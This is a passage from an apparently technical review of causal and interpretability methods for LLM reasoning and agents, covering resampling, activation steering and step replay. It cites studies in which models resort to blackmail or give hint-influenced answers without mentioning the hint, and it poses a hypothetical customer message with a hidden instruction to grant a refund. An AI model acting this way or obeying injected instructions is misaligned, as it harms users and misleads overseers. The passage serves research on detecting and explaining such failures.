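Earlier studies often edited chains of thought by hand. Macar and colleagues compared off-policy edits like these with on-policy ones. Both used sentences meant to discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, for example by expressing doubt, raising ethical concerns or suggesting alternatives. The researchers wrote some of the off-policy sentences themselves and took others from other models or from other runs of the same model. For the on-policy edits, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model at the point of the edit and kept those with the intended meaning.

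The off-policy sentences changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little. The resampled sentences had larger effects, in some cases reducing the rate by 100%. The researchers also examined how the text changed right after the insertion, within 128 characters, and did the same for maths problems:

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan shift | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan shift | Maths: no effect | Maths: plan shift |
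|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept to its plan. These local results are weaker evidence for on-policy edits than the outcomes are. For blackmail, resampled sentences shifted the plan only 3 to 5 percentage points more often than the others. Off-policy sentences shifted it in more than 60% of cases but barely changed how often the model resorted to blackmail. A "plan shift" in the next few words is therefore weak evidence about the final decision. In maths, hand-written sentences shifted the plan most often, and resampled ones were the most likely to have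 no effect.

The same sentence in the same place in a model's context has the same effect whether the model sampled it or a researcher wrote it, so any advantage of resampling must come from the sentences' content and how well they fit. In one example, the model writes that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, and the resampled sentence is "However, that's speculative." A hand-written counterpart, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", could go almost anywhere and is easier to ignore. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent write sentences with access to the model's token probabilities, and these still had less effect than resampled ones. A sentence's fit with the argument may therefore matter more than its probability.

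Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, show that a sentence the model would rarely write can have a large effect. They used 334 olympiad-level problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all of 128 attempts. They showed the model a reference solution and one of its own failed attempts, and asked it to find the first wrong step and write a replacement. Then they had it continue from there without the solution. The results, averaged over new rollouts, were:

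| Starting point | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| After the wrong step | 0.07% | 29 |
| Just before the wrong step | 0.07% | 31 |
| After a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |
| After a replacement written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |

Resampling from just before the error barely helped, so the model seldom found a useful step on its own. A single well-informed replacement step made success about 22 times as likely, even though Yang and colleagues discarded replacements that contained the final answer. An off-policy edit can therefore change the whole argument when it corrects an error with new information, though generic remarks about doubt may have little effect.

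Resampling and informed editing also measure different effects. Resampling shows what would happen if the model wrote one of its own likely alternatives, so a sentence it had a one-in-a-million chance of writing has practically no weight in the result. To learn whether a rare thought would change a decision, a researcher has to write it into the chain of thought.

### Transplanting text from one prompt to another

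Macar and colleagues also studied influences that a model doesn't mention. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint favouring a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then added its first sentence to the version of the prompt that had no hint and generated 100 continuations, repeated this with its first two sentences, and so on.

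The model gave the hinted answer more often when the transplanted text was longer. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence causing most of the increase. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly biases many small choices. For example, the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

The choice of chains explains part of the rise. All 40 end in the hinted answer, and any text that reasons toward B will make B more likely, whatever prompted it. Transplanting chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would show how much of the pattern is due to the hint. The early part of the curve is more informative because the text has not yet reached an answer.

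The same study used resampling to examine how a smaller model decides whether to interview job applicants. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no causal effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. Remarks that an applicant was too senior often lowered the chance of an interview. The researchers also compared résumés that were identical except for names suggesting a Black woman or a White man. In a regression, differences in the kinds of sentences that appeared accounted for 77.5% of the gap in decisions on average. That figure comes from correlations rather than resampling, so it is weaker evidence than the effects measured for individual sentences.

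Macar and colleagues call transplanting text "conceptually analogous" to activation patching. This is correct in the unrolled token loop, where the text is a variable that the researcher sets to its value from another run, which affects everything later. Transplanting text also avoids the problem of matching positions, because the sentences bring their positions with them. But the experiment replaces the whole text up to sentence i, whereas a typical patch changes one activation and leaves its neighbours unchanged. Isolating the effect of one sentence therefore requires comparing results for neighbouring values of i.

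A transplant also does not carry over the internal state of the hinted run. The model reads the sentences afresh under the prompt without the hint and computes new activations for them. The hint can normally influence the answer through the text or through attention to the prompt, and the four combinations of prompt and text separate these routes:

| Prompt | Reasoning text | How the hint can reach the answer |
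|---|---|---|
| With hint | Written with hint | Through the text and directly from the prompt |
| Without hint | Written with hint | Through the text only |
| With hint | Written without hint | Directly from the prompt only |
| Without hint | Written without hint | Not at all |

The experiment uses the second combination, which resembles denoising because it tests whether the text alone can restore the hinted answer. The third combination would resemble noising, and would test whether the hint still works when it has not influenced the text.

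In the hinted run, the activations at each word of the reasoning can contain information from the hint that the word itself does not express. A researcher could transplant the text once with those activations and once without, and let the model continue each time. The difference between the two results would show how much of the hint's influence the activations carry beyond the text.

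## Patching activations within one decision of a tool-using agent

Within a single decision, an agent's model generates text like any other language model, so a researcher can patch its activations in the usual way. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* (2026), argue that this will often explain little, because agents break three assumptions behind such methods:

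- Localizability: a few components or input positions, within a single step, account for the behaviour.
- Stationarity: the researcher has a fixed baseline run for comparison. An agent's prompt changes after every action, and a failure may appear many steps after the decision that caused it.
- A closed system: everything that determines the outcome is inside the model. A web agent can compute exactly the same thing before and after a website changes, and succeed only once.

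To separate the effects of the loop from those of a long prompt, a researcher can give a fresh copy of the model the complete prompt from one decision as a single text. The copy computes the same activations as the agent did, apart from rounding errors, because earlier steps affect the model only through the prompt. The activations can differ if the agent's stored activations still carry an earlier patch. If a difficulty remains with the pasted text, the loop did not cause it, although the loop may make such prompts more common.

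### Web agents that name missing elements

The same team's study of a small Qwen model on live websites provides most of the evidence. At each step, the prompt contains the task, a simplified version of the page, a list of every available action and up to three earlier steps. The model writes a one-sentence thought and then has to copy an action from the list. Aghzal and colleagues call an action hallucinated if it is not on the list. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced 2,071 actions in 300 episodes, and 32.6% of them were hallucinated. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the site of the car dealer CarMax, the agent tried to type into a nonexistent box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword". Clicking the "Shop" link would have been a valid start.

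Aghzal and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that make a prediction from an activation. At the last token of the prompt, a probe on layer 18 reached an AUC of 0.80, meaning that it scores a random hallucinated action higher than a random valid one 80% of the time. The model has not written anything yet at that point, and they infer that it has already committed to the hallucination. The probe alone doesn't establish this, because it could also do well by detecting pages where the model tends to make mistakes, such as those without a search box.

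Steering is a better test. Aghzal and colleagues turned the probes' weights into directions and added these to the activations to push them towards "valid". They tried this at the end of the prompt, at the start of the selector (the part of the action that identifies a page element) and at the start of the selector's value. The table gives the best result for each position and, for comparison, the best result from scaling whole components up or down.

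| Intervention | Hallucinations fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at the end of the prompt, layer 18 | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Steering at the start of the selector, layer 17 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Steering at the start of the selector's value, layer 18 | 46.3% | 10.1% |
| Scaling attention heads and other components | 8.9% | 2.4% |

Steering works best after the model has written its thought and the type of action, which is later than the point where the early probe makes its prediction. This suggests that the model probably hasn't fully made its choice when it finishes reading the prompt.

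If the best rates held for all actions, the share of hallucinations would fall from 32.6% to about 9.5%. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the 85% fix rate comes from the best of 30 combinations of position, layer and strength. All the fix rates are also multiples of 1/41, which suggests that the test used only 41 hallucinated actions. An action counts as "fixed" if it appears on the list, and the study does not report whether fixed actions helped the agent finish its task.

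The direction also depends on how the prompt presents the actions. When the researchers replaced the original JSON list with a numbered list of the same elements, the same steering fixed 58.1% of hallucinations instead of 85.4%, and still broke 7.0% of valid actions. This drop matters to anyone reusing the direction in a different agent. The loop doesn't cause it, because a scaffold normally keeps one format throughout a run and the drop would also occur with pasted prompts. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which patches models that read code outside any agent, also warns that results depend on the prompts, the type of corruption and the metric.

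### A decision in one place, computed in many

To find the responsible components, Aghzal and colleagues disturbed them one at a time, adding noise to single attention heads and multiplying the output of single feed-forward blocks (the parts of a layer that process each position separately) by ten. Most changes had little effect. Some turned valid actions into invalid ones, but the results looked like "VA R-1000000000", whereas natural hallucinations are plausible names for buttons and boxes. The researchers then tried dozens of combinations, and the best one, which tripled all the heads in layer 22 and halved the feed-forward blocks in layers 22 to 24, gave the 8.9% in the table.

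The gap between 8.9% and 85% suggests that localizability combines the claim that the information behind a decision is in one place with the claim that a few components compute it. The steering result supports the first claim for these web agents, and the scaling results count against the second. Scaling is imprecise, however, because it changes everything a component contributes, including what has nothing to do with the choice. Aghzal and colleagues reply that the steering result does not show which components or which parts of the input drive the decision. That is true, but a patch can show that a location matters without identifying either.

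They also tried to find which part of the input led the model to write "Search". In cases where it wrote that word, they added noise to one part of the prompt or response and measured the word's probability. It was 0.67 with noise in the task description, 0.68 with noise at the start of the selector, and 0.33 with noise in the action list. When they corrupted the action list and then restored clean activations, the probability rose by up to 0.36.

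This recovery is less informative than it looks, because the peak is in the last of the model's 28 layers. If the peak is also at the position that produces the word, as the nearly complete recovery suggests, restoring that activation would bring back the clean answer no matter what the researchers had corrupted. The initial drop is better evidence that the list matters, but it doesn't show which property of the list matters, and adding noise to a long list disturbs a lot of text at once.

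Noise in the action list changed valid choices only when the list was the model's only source for the selector's value. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same value before and could recover it from the record of its earlier actions. One intact source is enough to preserve the choice, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's "either" circuit. A researcher can corrupt both sources, or analyse steps with one source separately from steps with two.

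Any text that states a fact twice causes the same problem, so it would remain even if the prompt were pasted in rather than built up by a loop. But the loop makes it much more common, because each action leaves a copy of itself in the history. Some copies are outside the prompt, such as on disk. Patching the prompt's activations cannot reveal these, so here the difficulty comes from the loop itself. In one test in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), clearing an agent's reasoning after it had written its code to disk left its score unchanged at 0.7587, although the agent then reasoned two and a half times as much.

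### A direction that controls tool calls

More careful experiments might do better than the web-agent study. Aghzal and colleagues anticipate this objection in their position paper and answer that existing tools give partial insights but not an explanation that people can act on. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) show what a careful design can achieve in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*. They asked what determines whether a model calls a tool or answers in text. In Qwen3-8B, the first token reveals the choice because every tool call opens with a special marker.

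They found that a single verb can flip the decision. Asked to "write" a function, the model calls a tool that writes files, and asked to "discuss" the same function, it replies in text. The researchers built 500 pairs of coding prompts that differed only in such a verb, keeping only pairs in which the swap worked. They used 300 to find the mechanism and 200 to test it:

1. They copied activations from the "write" run into the "discuss" run, one layer and position at a time. In early layers the effect was strongest at the verb, and in later layers at the last token of the prompt. Patching that last token at layer 24 of 36 produced a tool call on all 200 test prompts.
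2. They averaged the difference between the two runs at that location over the 300 pairs. The result is a single vector.
3. They added the vector to the "discuss" prompts and subtracted it from the "write" prompts.

Adding the vector raised the rate of tool calls from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the rate from 100% to 0%. The average logit of the marker rose from 25.11 to 32.50 on "discuss" prompts, compared with 32.28 on unmodified "write" prompts. This is a recovery of 1.03 on the scale used for patching, calculated as (32.50 − 25.11)/(32.28 − 25.11). In a separate control at the same layer, adding a random vector of equal length produced calls on 18.7% of "discuss" prompts, and subtracting one prevented 2.3% of calls on "write" prompts.

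The tendency to call tools comes largely from the scaffold's instructions on how to format a call. For neutral verbs such as "handle", the average probability of a call was 0.85 with those instructions and almost zero without them. Verbs such as "discuss" suppress this tendency, lowering the probability to 0.004. Gong and colleagues broke the feed-forward blocks' outputs into features and switched off the five that contributed most to the suppression. This raised the rate of calls on "discuss" prompts to 25.5%, so these features cause some of the suppression but far from all of it. Reproducing the decision accurately required many components.

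As in the web agent, one direction at one position can control the decision even though many components compute it. The coding prompts were single requests with no earlier steps, so a computation can be spread across a network without a loop.

Gong and colleagues then applied the same vector at individual decisions in customer-service conversations from the τ²-Bench benchmark. These prompts contained 5,385 to 15,690 tokens, 16 to 43 tools and a history of earlier calls. Subtracting the vector prevented 36.7% of tool calls, and adding it turned 70.0% of text replies into calls. Random vectors of the same length changed 1.5% and 0% of decisions, respectively.

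The results varied widely across seven models, each with its own vector. Subtracting the vector prevented 37% to 97% of calls, and adding it produced calls in 7.5% to 92% of text turns. For two models, the researchers had built the vector from τ²-Bench conversations instead of coding tasks. One of the two had the weakest result for addition and the other had the strongest, so a mismatch between coding and conversation can't explain all the variation. The long histories don't prevent this kind of intervention from working. But the conversations differ from the coding prompts in length, subject, number of tools and history, so it is unclear which of these weakened the effect in Qwen3-8B.

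### Matched pairs from a saved state

In the web-agent study, Aghzal and colleagues report that removing the chosen action failed to produce a hallucination in 62% of cases because the model chose another valid action. A researcher could discard these matched pairs and keep the other 38%, much as Gong and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the verb flipped the decision. Replacing the removed action with another of the same length would also keep later positions aligned. However, filtering would limit the conclusions to the kinds of prompt that pass the filter, and a model that has lost its preferred option may hallucinate for different reasons from one that ignores a good option.

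One step after the change, the two versions of a run chose the same element in only 28.1% of pairs, and the word overlap between their pages was 0.52, where 1 means identical. The overlap rose to 0.63 and then 0.67 over the next two steps, so the pages did not keep diverging. Aghzal and colleagues do not compare this with two unmodified runs of the same task, which might also diverge on live websites.

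This divergence comes from the loop, but it doesn't affect a comparison between two versions of one step. A researcher can save that step's prompt and change one thing in it. The saved prompt gives the same baseline every time, which restores stationarity for that decision without needing the website. To let the agent continue from there, the researcher also has to restore the environment. *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) does this by replaying recorded steps in simulated environments.

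The saved state must include the model's entire input, because restoring the environment alone does not guarantee the same prompt. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) describes agents that can return to an earlier checkpoint. Two decisions made from the same checkpoint share the environment's state and the retained history, but the model's context and its memory of abandoned attempts may differ.

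Researchers also can't tell from a saved prompt which step to study. In an example from the position paper, the task is to find Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics on ESPN's website, but the agent clicks through to Wikipedia. Every later step could be a sensible response to the page the agent is on, so patching the last step might reveal nothing wrong. The loop causes this problem, and solving it involves replacing earlier steps and rerunning the agent.

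Hallucinated page elements are a poor example of such delayed failures, because the error is visible within one response when compared with a list in the same prompt. The study is therefore much better evidence about long, varied prompts than about errors that build up over many steps. Aghzal and colleagues classify hallucinated elements as trajectory errors because they reflect a strategy that doesn't fit the website, but they acknowledge in their position paper that the distinction between surface errors and trajectory errors is not sharp.

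### The environment as a mechanism

The closed-system assumption holds when a researcher asks why the model chose an action, because everything the model observed is already in the prompt and the environment can't interfere before the response is finished. It doesn't hold for explaining why a task failed, since the environment also affects the outcome. For example, the same click may open a product page one day and a maintenance notice the next.

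One remedy is to record the environment's responses and replay them, which works as long as the patched agent takes the recorded actions. Suppose the unpatched agent clicked "Shop" and the recording contains the page that opened. If the patch makes the agent click "Sell" instead, the recording has no page to return. Feeding the agent the "Shop" page anyway would measure the patch's effect with the page held fixed, in a situation the website would never produce.

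The other remedy is to include the environment in the causal model as a mechanism, as the unrolled model of an agent already does. The researcher has to be able to run this mechanism but doesn't need to know its internal workings. Aghzal and colleagues say that current interpretability methods have no framework for causes that cross the boundary of the model. This is a fair description of the tools, which record and edit only activations, but the theory of causal abstraction does allow the environment to be included as a mechanism.

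In practice, researchers still can't copy or reset many live environments. Even if they could copy an environment perfectly, explanations of separate decisions would together explain the run only if they also predicted the state from which the next decision starts.

### Past the first call

Gong and colleagues measured their vector's effect only on the first token. This showed whether the model began a tool call, but not whether it chose the right tool, gave valid arguments or completed the task. The τ²-Bench tests used real conversation histories but did not continue them after the altered decision. An agent that skips a call because of the vector might make it on the next turn, so the vector's effect on the rest of the run is unknown.

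The same gap exists for the choice between tools. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over two or three example requests for each tool. Adding the difference between two tools' averages switched the call to the intended tool in 56–78% of test pairs, depending on the model, and in 31–43% of individual calls from stored conversations. Their main experiments steer once, in the last layer at the end of the prompt, which affects only the first token of the response. This steering could never switch the call from "get_weather" to "get_news", because both names begin with the same token and every later token depends on the unaltered prompt.

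Wu and colleagues write that steering inside live agent loops "remains untested". They did run 20 live airline tasks, but instead of steering, they replaced the tool that the model called with the one whose average activation was closest to the model's activation. Changes in success rate ranged from −30 to +5 percentage points across five models. None was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 20 tasks.

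Two studies followed the effects of an intervention beyond a single decision. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, added a tool-calling direction to the model's activations at every position and let the model use a real search engine. On questions about obscure subjects, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B rose from 0.29 with no searches to 0.56 with about 1.1 searches per question. This is a run-forward effect measured at the final answer, but with so few searches the agent has little chance to react to the consequences of its own actions.

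In *REVEAL*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested longer tasks. They fed a stronger model's successful and failed runs through a smaller model and recorded its activations. They built a direction from the differences and added it once before every response while the smaller model worked on 89 command-line tasks. Qwen3.6-27B solved 35 tasks (39.3%) with the direction and 30 (33.7%) without it. The two other models solved five and six more tasks with it.

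All three models improved, but the gains are small given that each task was attempted only once. The stronger model's runs came from the same benchmark, so the test included tasks that were used to build the direction. The main comparison also lacks a control using a random direction of equal length, which would show whether any disturbance of that size helps.

The researchers added the direction before every response, so the result can't show which decisions made the difference. To find out, they could add it at a single step of a saved run and compare how the agent continues with and without it, starting from the same copy of the environment.

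## Replacing a step and running the agent again

Researchers can also treat whole steps as the variables. A step might be a decision to issue a refund, the result of a tool call or an edit to the agent's history. The researcher restores the agent to the moment before the step, changes the step, lets the agent continue and compares the outcomes. Like replacing sentences, this method works without access to the network's internals. It measures how the change affects the rest of the run, but it can't show how the network made its decision.

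### Resampling a decision

Causal Agent Replay, a tool released in June 2026, uses Shah's causal model of a run, in which the agent at each step k draws an action from its language model's probabilities for s_k, all the text it has at that point. Shah defines five interventions at step k:

- draw the action again from the same model and text
- force a particular action
- replace the tool's result
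- edit the history that the agent reads
- switch to a different model from step k onwards

After any of these, the agent makes all its later decisions afresh.

Editing the history changes only what the agent reads. If the agent deleted a file, removing the deletion from its history doesn't bring the file back. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) explain in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that such an edit targets a direct effect of the history, with the environment held fixed. To measure the total effect of the deletion, a researcher has to restart the agent from before it happened.

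To find the step that caused a failure, Shah keeps everything before step k, redraws step k, runs the agent to the end many times and records how often it still fails. The method repeats this for every step. The difficulty is that redrawing one step also redraws all the later ones. Suppose a support agent looks up an order, decides whether to grant an improper refund and writes a confirmation. It grants the refund 30% of the time, whatever the lookup returns, and did so in the run under study. The failure rates after resampling are:

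- confirmation: 100%, because the agent has already granted the refund
- decision: 30%
- lookup: also 30%, because the agent has to make the decision again

The lookup seems to matter as much as the decision, although it has no influence on the refund. Shah therefore defines the point of commitment as the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero. Here, that step is the decision.

The step identified as the point of commitment can depend on the number of reruns. If redrawing the confirmation prevented the failure 5% of the time, 20 reruns would produce about one success, too few to distinguish from zero. With 200 reruns, there would be about ten successes, and the confirmation would be identified as the point of commitment instead.

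### Two mistakes in one run

The latest-step rule is less useful when a run contains two separate mistakes. In the constructed cases below, the original run contained both mistakes, and each has an independent 30% chance of happening again when the agent redraws the step where it occurred.

In the first case, the agent opens the wrong customer's account and then skips a check before emailing the details. The run fails only if both happen. Resampling the check lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, and resampling the lookup lowers it to 9%, because the agent then redoes both steps. The rule selects the check, which is the last point at which a new decision could have prevented the failure, but the wrong lookup was just as necessary for the failure.

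In the second case, the agent leaks data in an email and later grants an improper refund, and either mistake alone counts as a failure. Resampling the refund doesn't prevent failure, because the leak has already happened. Resampling the email lowers the failure rate to 51%, so the rule selects the email. If a developer fixed only the email step, the agent would still grant improper refunds.

*EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark for robot agents that carry out laboratory experiments, attributes a failure to the earliest uncorrected error after which the run can no longer succeed. In both cases above, this gives the same step as Shah's rule, even though the two rules sound like opposites. The steps match because the last chance to save a run ends with the error that makes failure certain.

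### Sharing the credit

Shah's second method divides responsibility between steps using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. It considers every order in which the researcher could fix the steps at their original actions, and averages how much each step adds to the failure rate. For the lookup and the check:

| Steps fixed at their original actions | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
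| Lookup only | 0.30 |
| Check only | 0.30 |
| Both | 1 |

Fixing either the lookup or the check first adds 0.21, and then fixing the other adds 0.70. Each step's share is the average of these, 0.455. The total is 0.91 rather than 1 because the agent would have failed 9% of the time anyway.

These are the exact values for one of Shah's test cases, a synthetic model whose outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong. Repeated runs gave estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and a total of 0.909, compared with the analytic 0.91. The two shares add up to only 0.89, so the rest of the total must come from rounding and a small estimate for a third, irrelevant step.

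The calculation requires fixing a later action after redrawing an earlier one, which can produce a run that makes no sense. For example, the agent might email details from an account that it never opened in the new run. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) avoids this by keeping a recorded action only if the new run reaches the same state as the original, and redrawing it otherwise. This rule also gives no credit to the irrelevant lookup in the refund example if the new lookup leads to the same state, because the agent then keeps its recorded decision and the run still fails.

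The tests of the method used small environments where runs often return to the same state. A language-model agent's state includes its whole transcript, so rewording one sentence would change every later state. A researcher could compare simplified states instead, but these may omit details that matter later, such as the shopping agent's running total.

### Failed runs of real coding agents

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, applied a similar method to 47 failed runs of a coding agent built on Qwen3.6-27B. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. The researchers restored the agent's files and history at many points in each run and let it continue from there, for a total of about 331 continuations per run.

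Let V_k be the chance of success if the agent continues after step k. Resampling step k means continuing after step k − 1, so in a failed run Shah measures an effect of V_{k−1}. Shen and colleagues instead look for the largest drop, V_{k−1} − V_k. The drop is zero for an irrelevant step, because the chance of success is the same before and after it. Sentence resampling similarly compares continuations with and without the original sentence.

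For the constructed cases, the three measures are:

| Failure requires | Step | Effect of resampling | Drop at the step | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes | Lookup | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| Both mistakes | Check | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.455 |
| Either mistake | Email | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 |
| Either mistake | Refund | 0 | 0 | 0.245 |

Like the Shapley shares, the drops add up to the total effect, but they depend on the order of events. The lookup's drop is only 0.21 because the agent still had a 70% chance of catching the mistake.

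In one coding run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from just before step 6. At that step, it ran a search that led it to focus on the wrong class, and it succeeded in 0 of 32 continuations from just after. But in 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the lost chance of success, so for those runs the question of which step caused the failure has no good answer.

Shen and colleagues also identified a point of no return, after which they could be 95% confident that the chance of success was below 15%. This point came a median of 6 steps after the largest drop. Shah's rule would select a step near the point of no return, so it would often be several steps late for a developer trying to find what went wrong. It would be more useful for deciding when to give up on a run. Shen and colleagues estimate that restarting at the point of no return would raise the success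 rate on these tasks from 44% to 53%, and restarting at the largest drop would raise it to 56%.

### Restoring the same situation

Shah excluded real tools with side effects and validated Causal Agent Replay only on synthetic models with known causes. The results show that the estimators work when the model of the run is correct, but not that a researcher can restore a real agent accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Shah reports no figure for how often replayed actions match the originals.

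Their own experiment shows how a restored run can go wrong unnoticed. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, and continued from each with a fixed script instead of a language model. Five restored copies of each state always behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The differences arose because the saved state left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The differences never changed the final result, but the script retried failed calls, and a language model might have reacted differently.

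Shen and colleagues handled side effects by running the agent in containers without network access. They repeated the recorded commands, compared every result with the original and discarded runs that didn't match, which left 74% of the runs. This approach handles edits to files, but it can't undo an email sent to a customer.

### Looking for a repair

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, released in May 2026, ask whether a better version of a step would have saved the run. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes three small corrections. The step counts as responsible if at least one of them turns failure into success:

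CRS(s_i) = 1 if any of the three corrected runs succeeds, and 0 otherwise

The causal responsibility score (CRS) measures whether the method can find a repair at a given step, while Shah's resampling measures what happens on average when the same agent decides again. A repairable step was not necessarily wrong, since a late step can correct an earlier mistake.

CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%). The prompt for proposing corrections included the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Bonagiri and colleagues also tested some of the runs without it:

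| Task | Failures repaired | How they determined the new outcome | Change in success per correction without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 173 of 330 | A model's prediction | +0.6 points |
| Programming | 201 of 488 | Running the code | +6.4 points |
| Web questions | 32 of 146 | A model's prediction | −21.2 points |
| Medical browsing | 149 of 335 | A model's prediction | −6.0 points |

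Only the 201 programming repairs come from running the changed code. The other 354 depend on a model's judgement of what would have happened. The large fall on web questions suggests that the answer guided many of those repairs, regardless of the instruction.

Accepting the best of three attempts can also make a step look responsible by chance. If each rerun independently had a 7% chance of success regardless of the correction, a given step would look responsible 20% of the time, and at least one step in a ten-step run would look responsible 89% of the time.

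Canale and Soulis (2026) correct for this luck with a placebo in *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark for models that diagnose agent failures. They restore a simulated retail office, replace one action and let the agent continue five times. As the placebo, they do the same with the original action and subtract its success rate. After this correction, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points on 62 failures, so replacing a single action can repair many failures. Forcing a strong model to make its repair at the last step reduced the improvement by 17.1 points.

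### Replacing one reply

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Turn Surgery, a method for testing whether a model's earlier replies harm its later ones. In the conversations, a simulated user reveals a task bit by bit. The researchers replace one of the model's replies with "Acknowledged", replay the recorded user messages and let the model write all its later replies again.

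The model's later steps are therefore generated again, but the user's replies are kept from the original run, so the measured effect excludes anything that would happen because the user reacted differently. For example, if the model originally asked "Which year?" and the user replied "2019", replacing the question leaves a conversation that contains the answer without the question.

Li and colleagues selected 237 conversations in which the model did worse than when it received the whole task at once. Replacing a reply raised the final score by an average of 0.148 on a scale from 0 to 1. At least one replacement helped in 63.7% of the conversations. Among the 157 with a pass-or-fail score, 48.4% had a replacement that turned failure into success. The researchers tested about six replies per conversation, which also raises these percentages because only one replacement had to work.

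Li and colleagues chose conversations that had gone badly, so some would probably improve if the model just tried again. On 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, they compared each replacement with a new run that kept the original reply. The replacement scored 0.0847 higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.154. This is better evidence that the replies themselves matter. The 0.148 average comes from a different set of conversations, so subtracting 0.0847 from it doesn't show how much of it is luck.

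### When steps are an abstraction of activations

A step-level model describes the same run as an activation-level model, but its alignment map keeps only the text and the environment's state. If the software sends the whole text to the model at every step, the text determines the probabilities of the next action. Any two runs with the same text and environment then have the same probabilities for all later steps, even if the network produced that text differently. The step-level model is therefore an exact causal abstraction for interventions on actions, tool results and history. But this abstraction is trivial, because its mechanism for choosing an action is the whole network.

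For the abstraction to cover activation patches as well, each patch needs a matching intervention on steps. A patch at step k changes the probability of each action a from π(a | s_k) to some new value π′(a | s_k). The matching intervention uses the new probabilities at step k and the original ones afterwards. The step-level model then predicts:

P(failure | patch) = Σ_a π′(a | s_k) · P(failure | a forced at step k)

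The step-level model assumes that the patch affects the outcome only through the action. This can be false if the software keeps activations that the patch altered, or if the researcher has grouped many texts under one label, such as "refuse". Under that label, a firm refusal and a hesitant one count as the same action, although the agent may be more likely to reverse the hesitant one later. Without such labels, however, the step-level model is as complicated as the transcript.

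Patching can't explain some decisive steps because they depend on random draws. The 32 continuations from before step 6 of the coding run started from the same text, so their activations were the same, apart from rounding errors, until a random draw separated them. These shared activations can explain why the agent had roughly a 28% chance of success, but not why one continuation succeeded and another failed.

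### Joining the two levels

Several studies have combined part of a step-level experiment with activation patching. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) adds or removes a suggestion in the prompt, keeps the response fixed and patches activations to find where the suggestion has its effect. Patching filler words in the response had more effect than patching the question in a Gemma model, but less in a DeepSeek model. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) describes patching one activation early in a response and letting the model continue, but within a single response rather than an agent's run.

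The Turn Surgery study comes closest. After replacing a reply, the researchers restored the original activation at the end of the last user message, one layer at a time, and let Qwen3-14B write its final answer. The user messages were identical in both runs, so positions could be matched between them. If that activation carried the harm done by the original reply, restoring it should have undone the improvement from replacing the reply. On a task of describing data in words, the layer-by-layer results for two sets of conversations agreed only moderately (correlation 0.46). In the second set, the confidence intervals for the preselected layers included zero, so the experiment did not establish which activations carry the effect.

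In an agent's run, the patch has to come at the decision itself, because the two versions soon diverge, as they did for Aghzal and colleagues. For example, suppose a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to grant a refund. A researcher could test both levels as follows:

1. Restore the agent to just before its decision, and make a second version of the prompt with a harmless sentence of the same length in place of the instruction.
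2. Force a typical refund and a typical refusal in the original prompt, and let the agent continue many times from each. Suppose 95% of runs fail after the refund and 10% after the refusal, because the agent sometimes rereads the instruction and changes its mind.
3. Copy an activation from the harmless prompt into the original one, let the agent write its own decision, then remove the patch and any stored activations and let the agent continue. Suppose it refuses 80% of the time.

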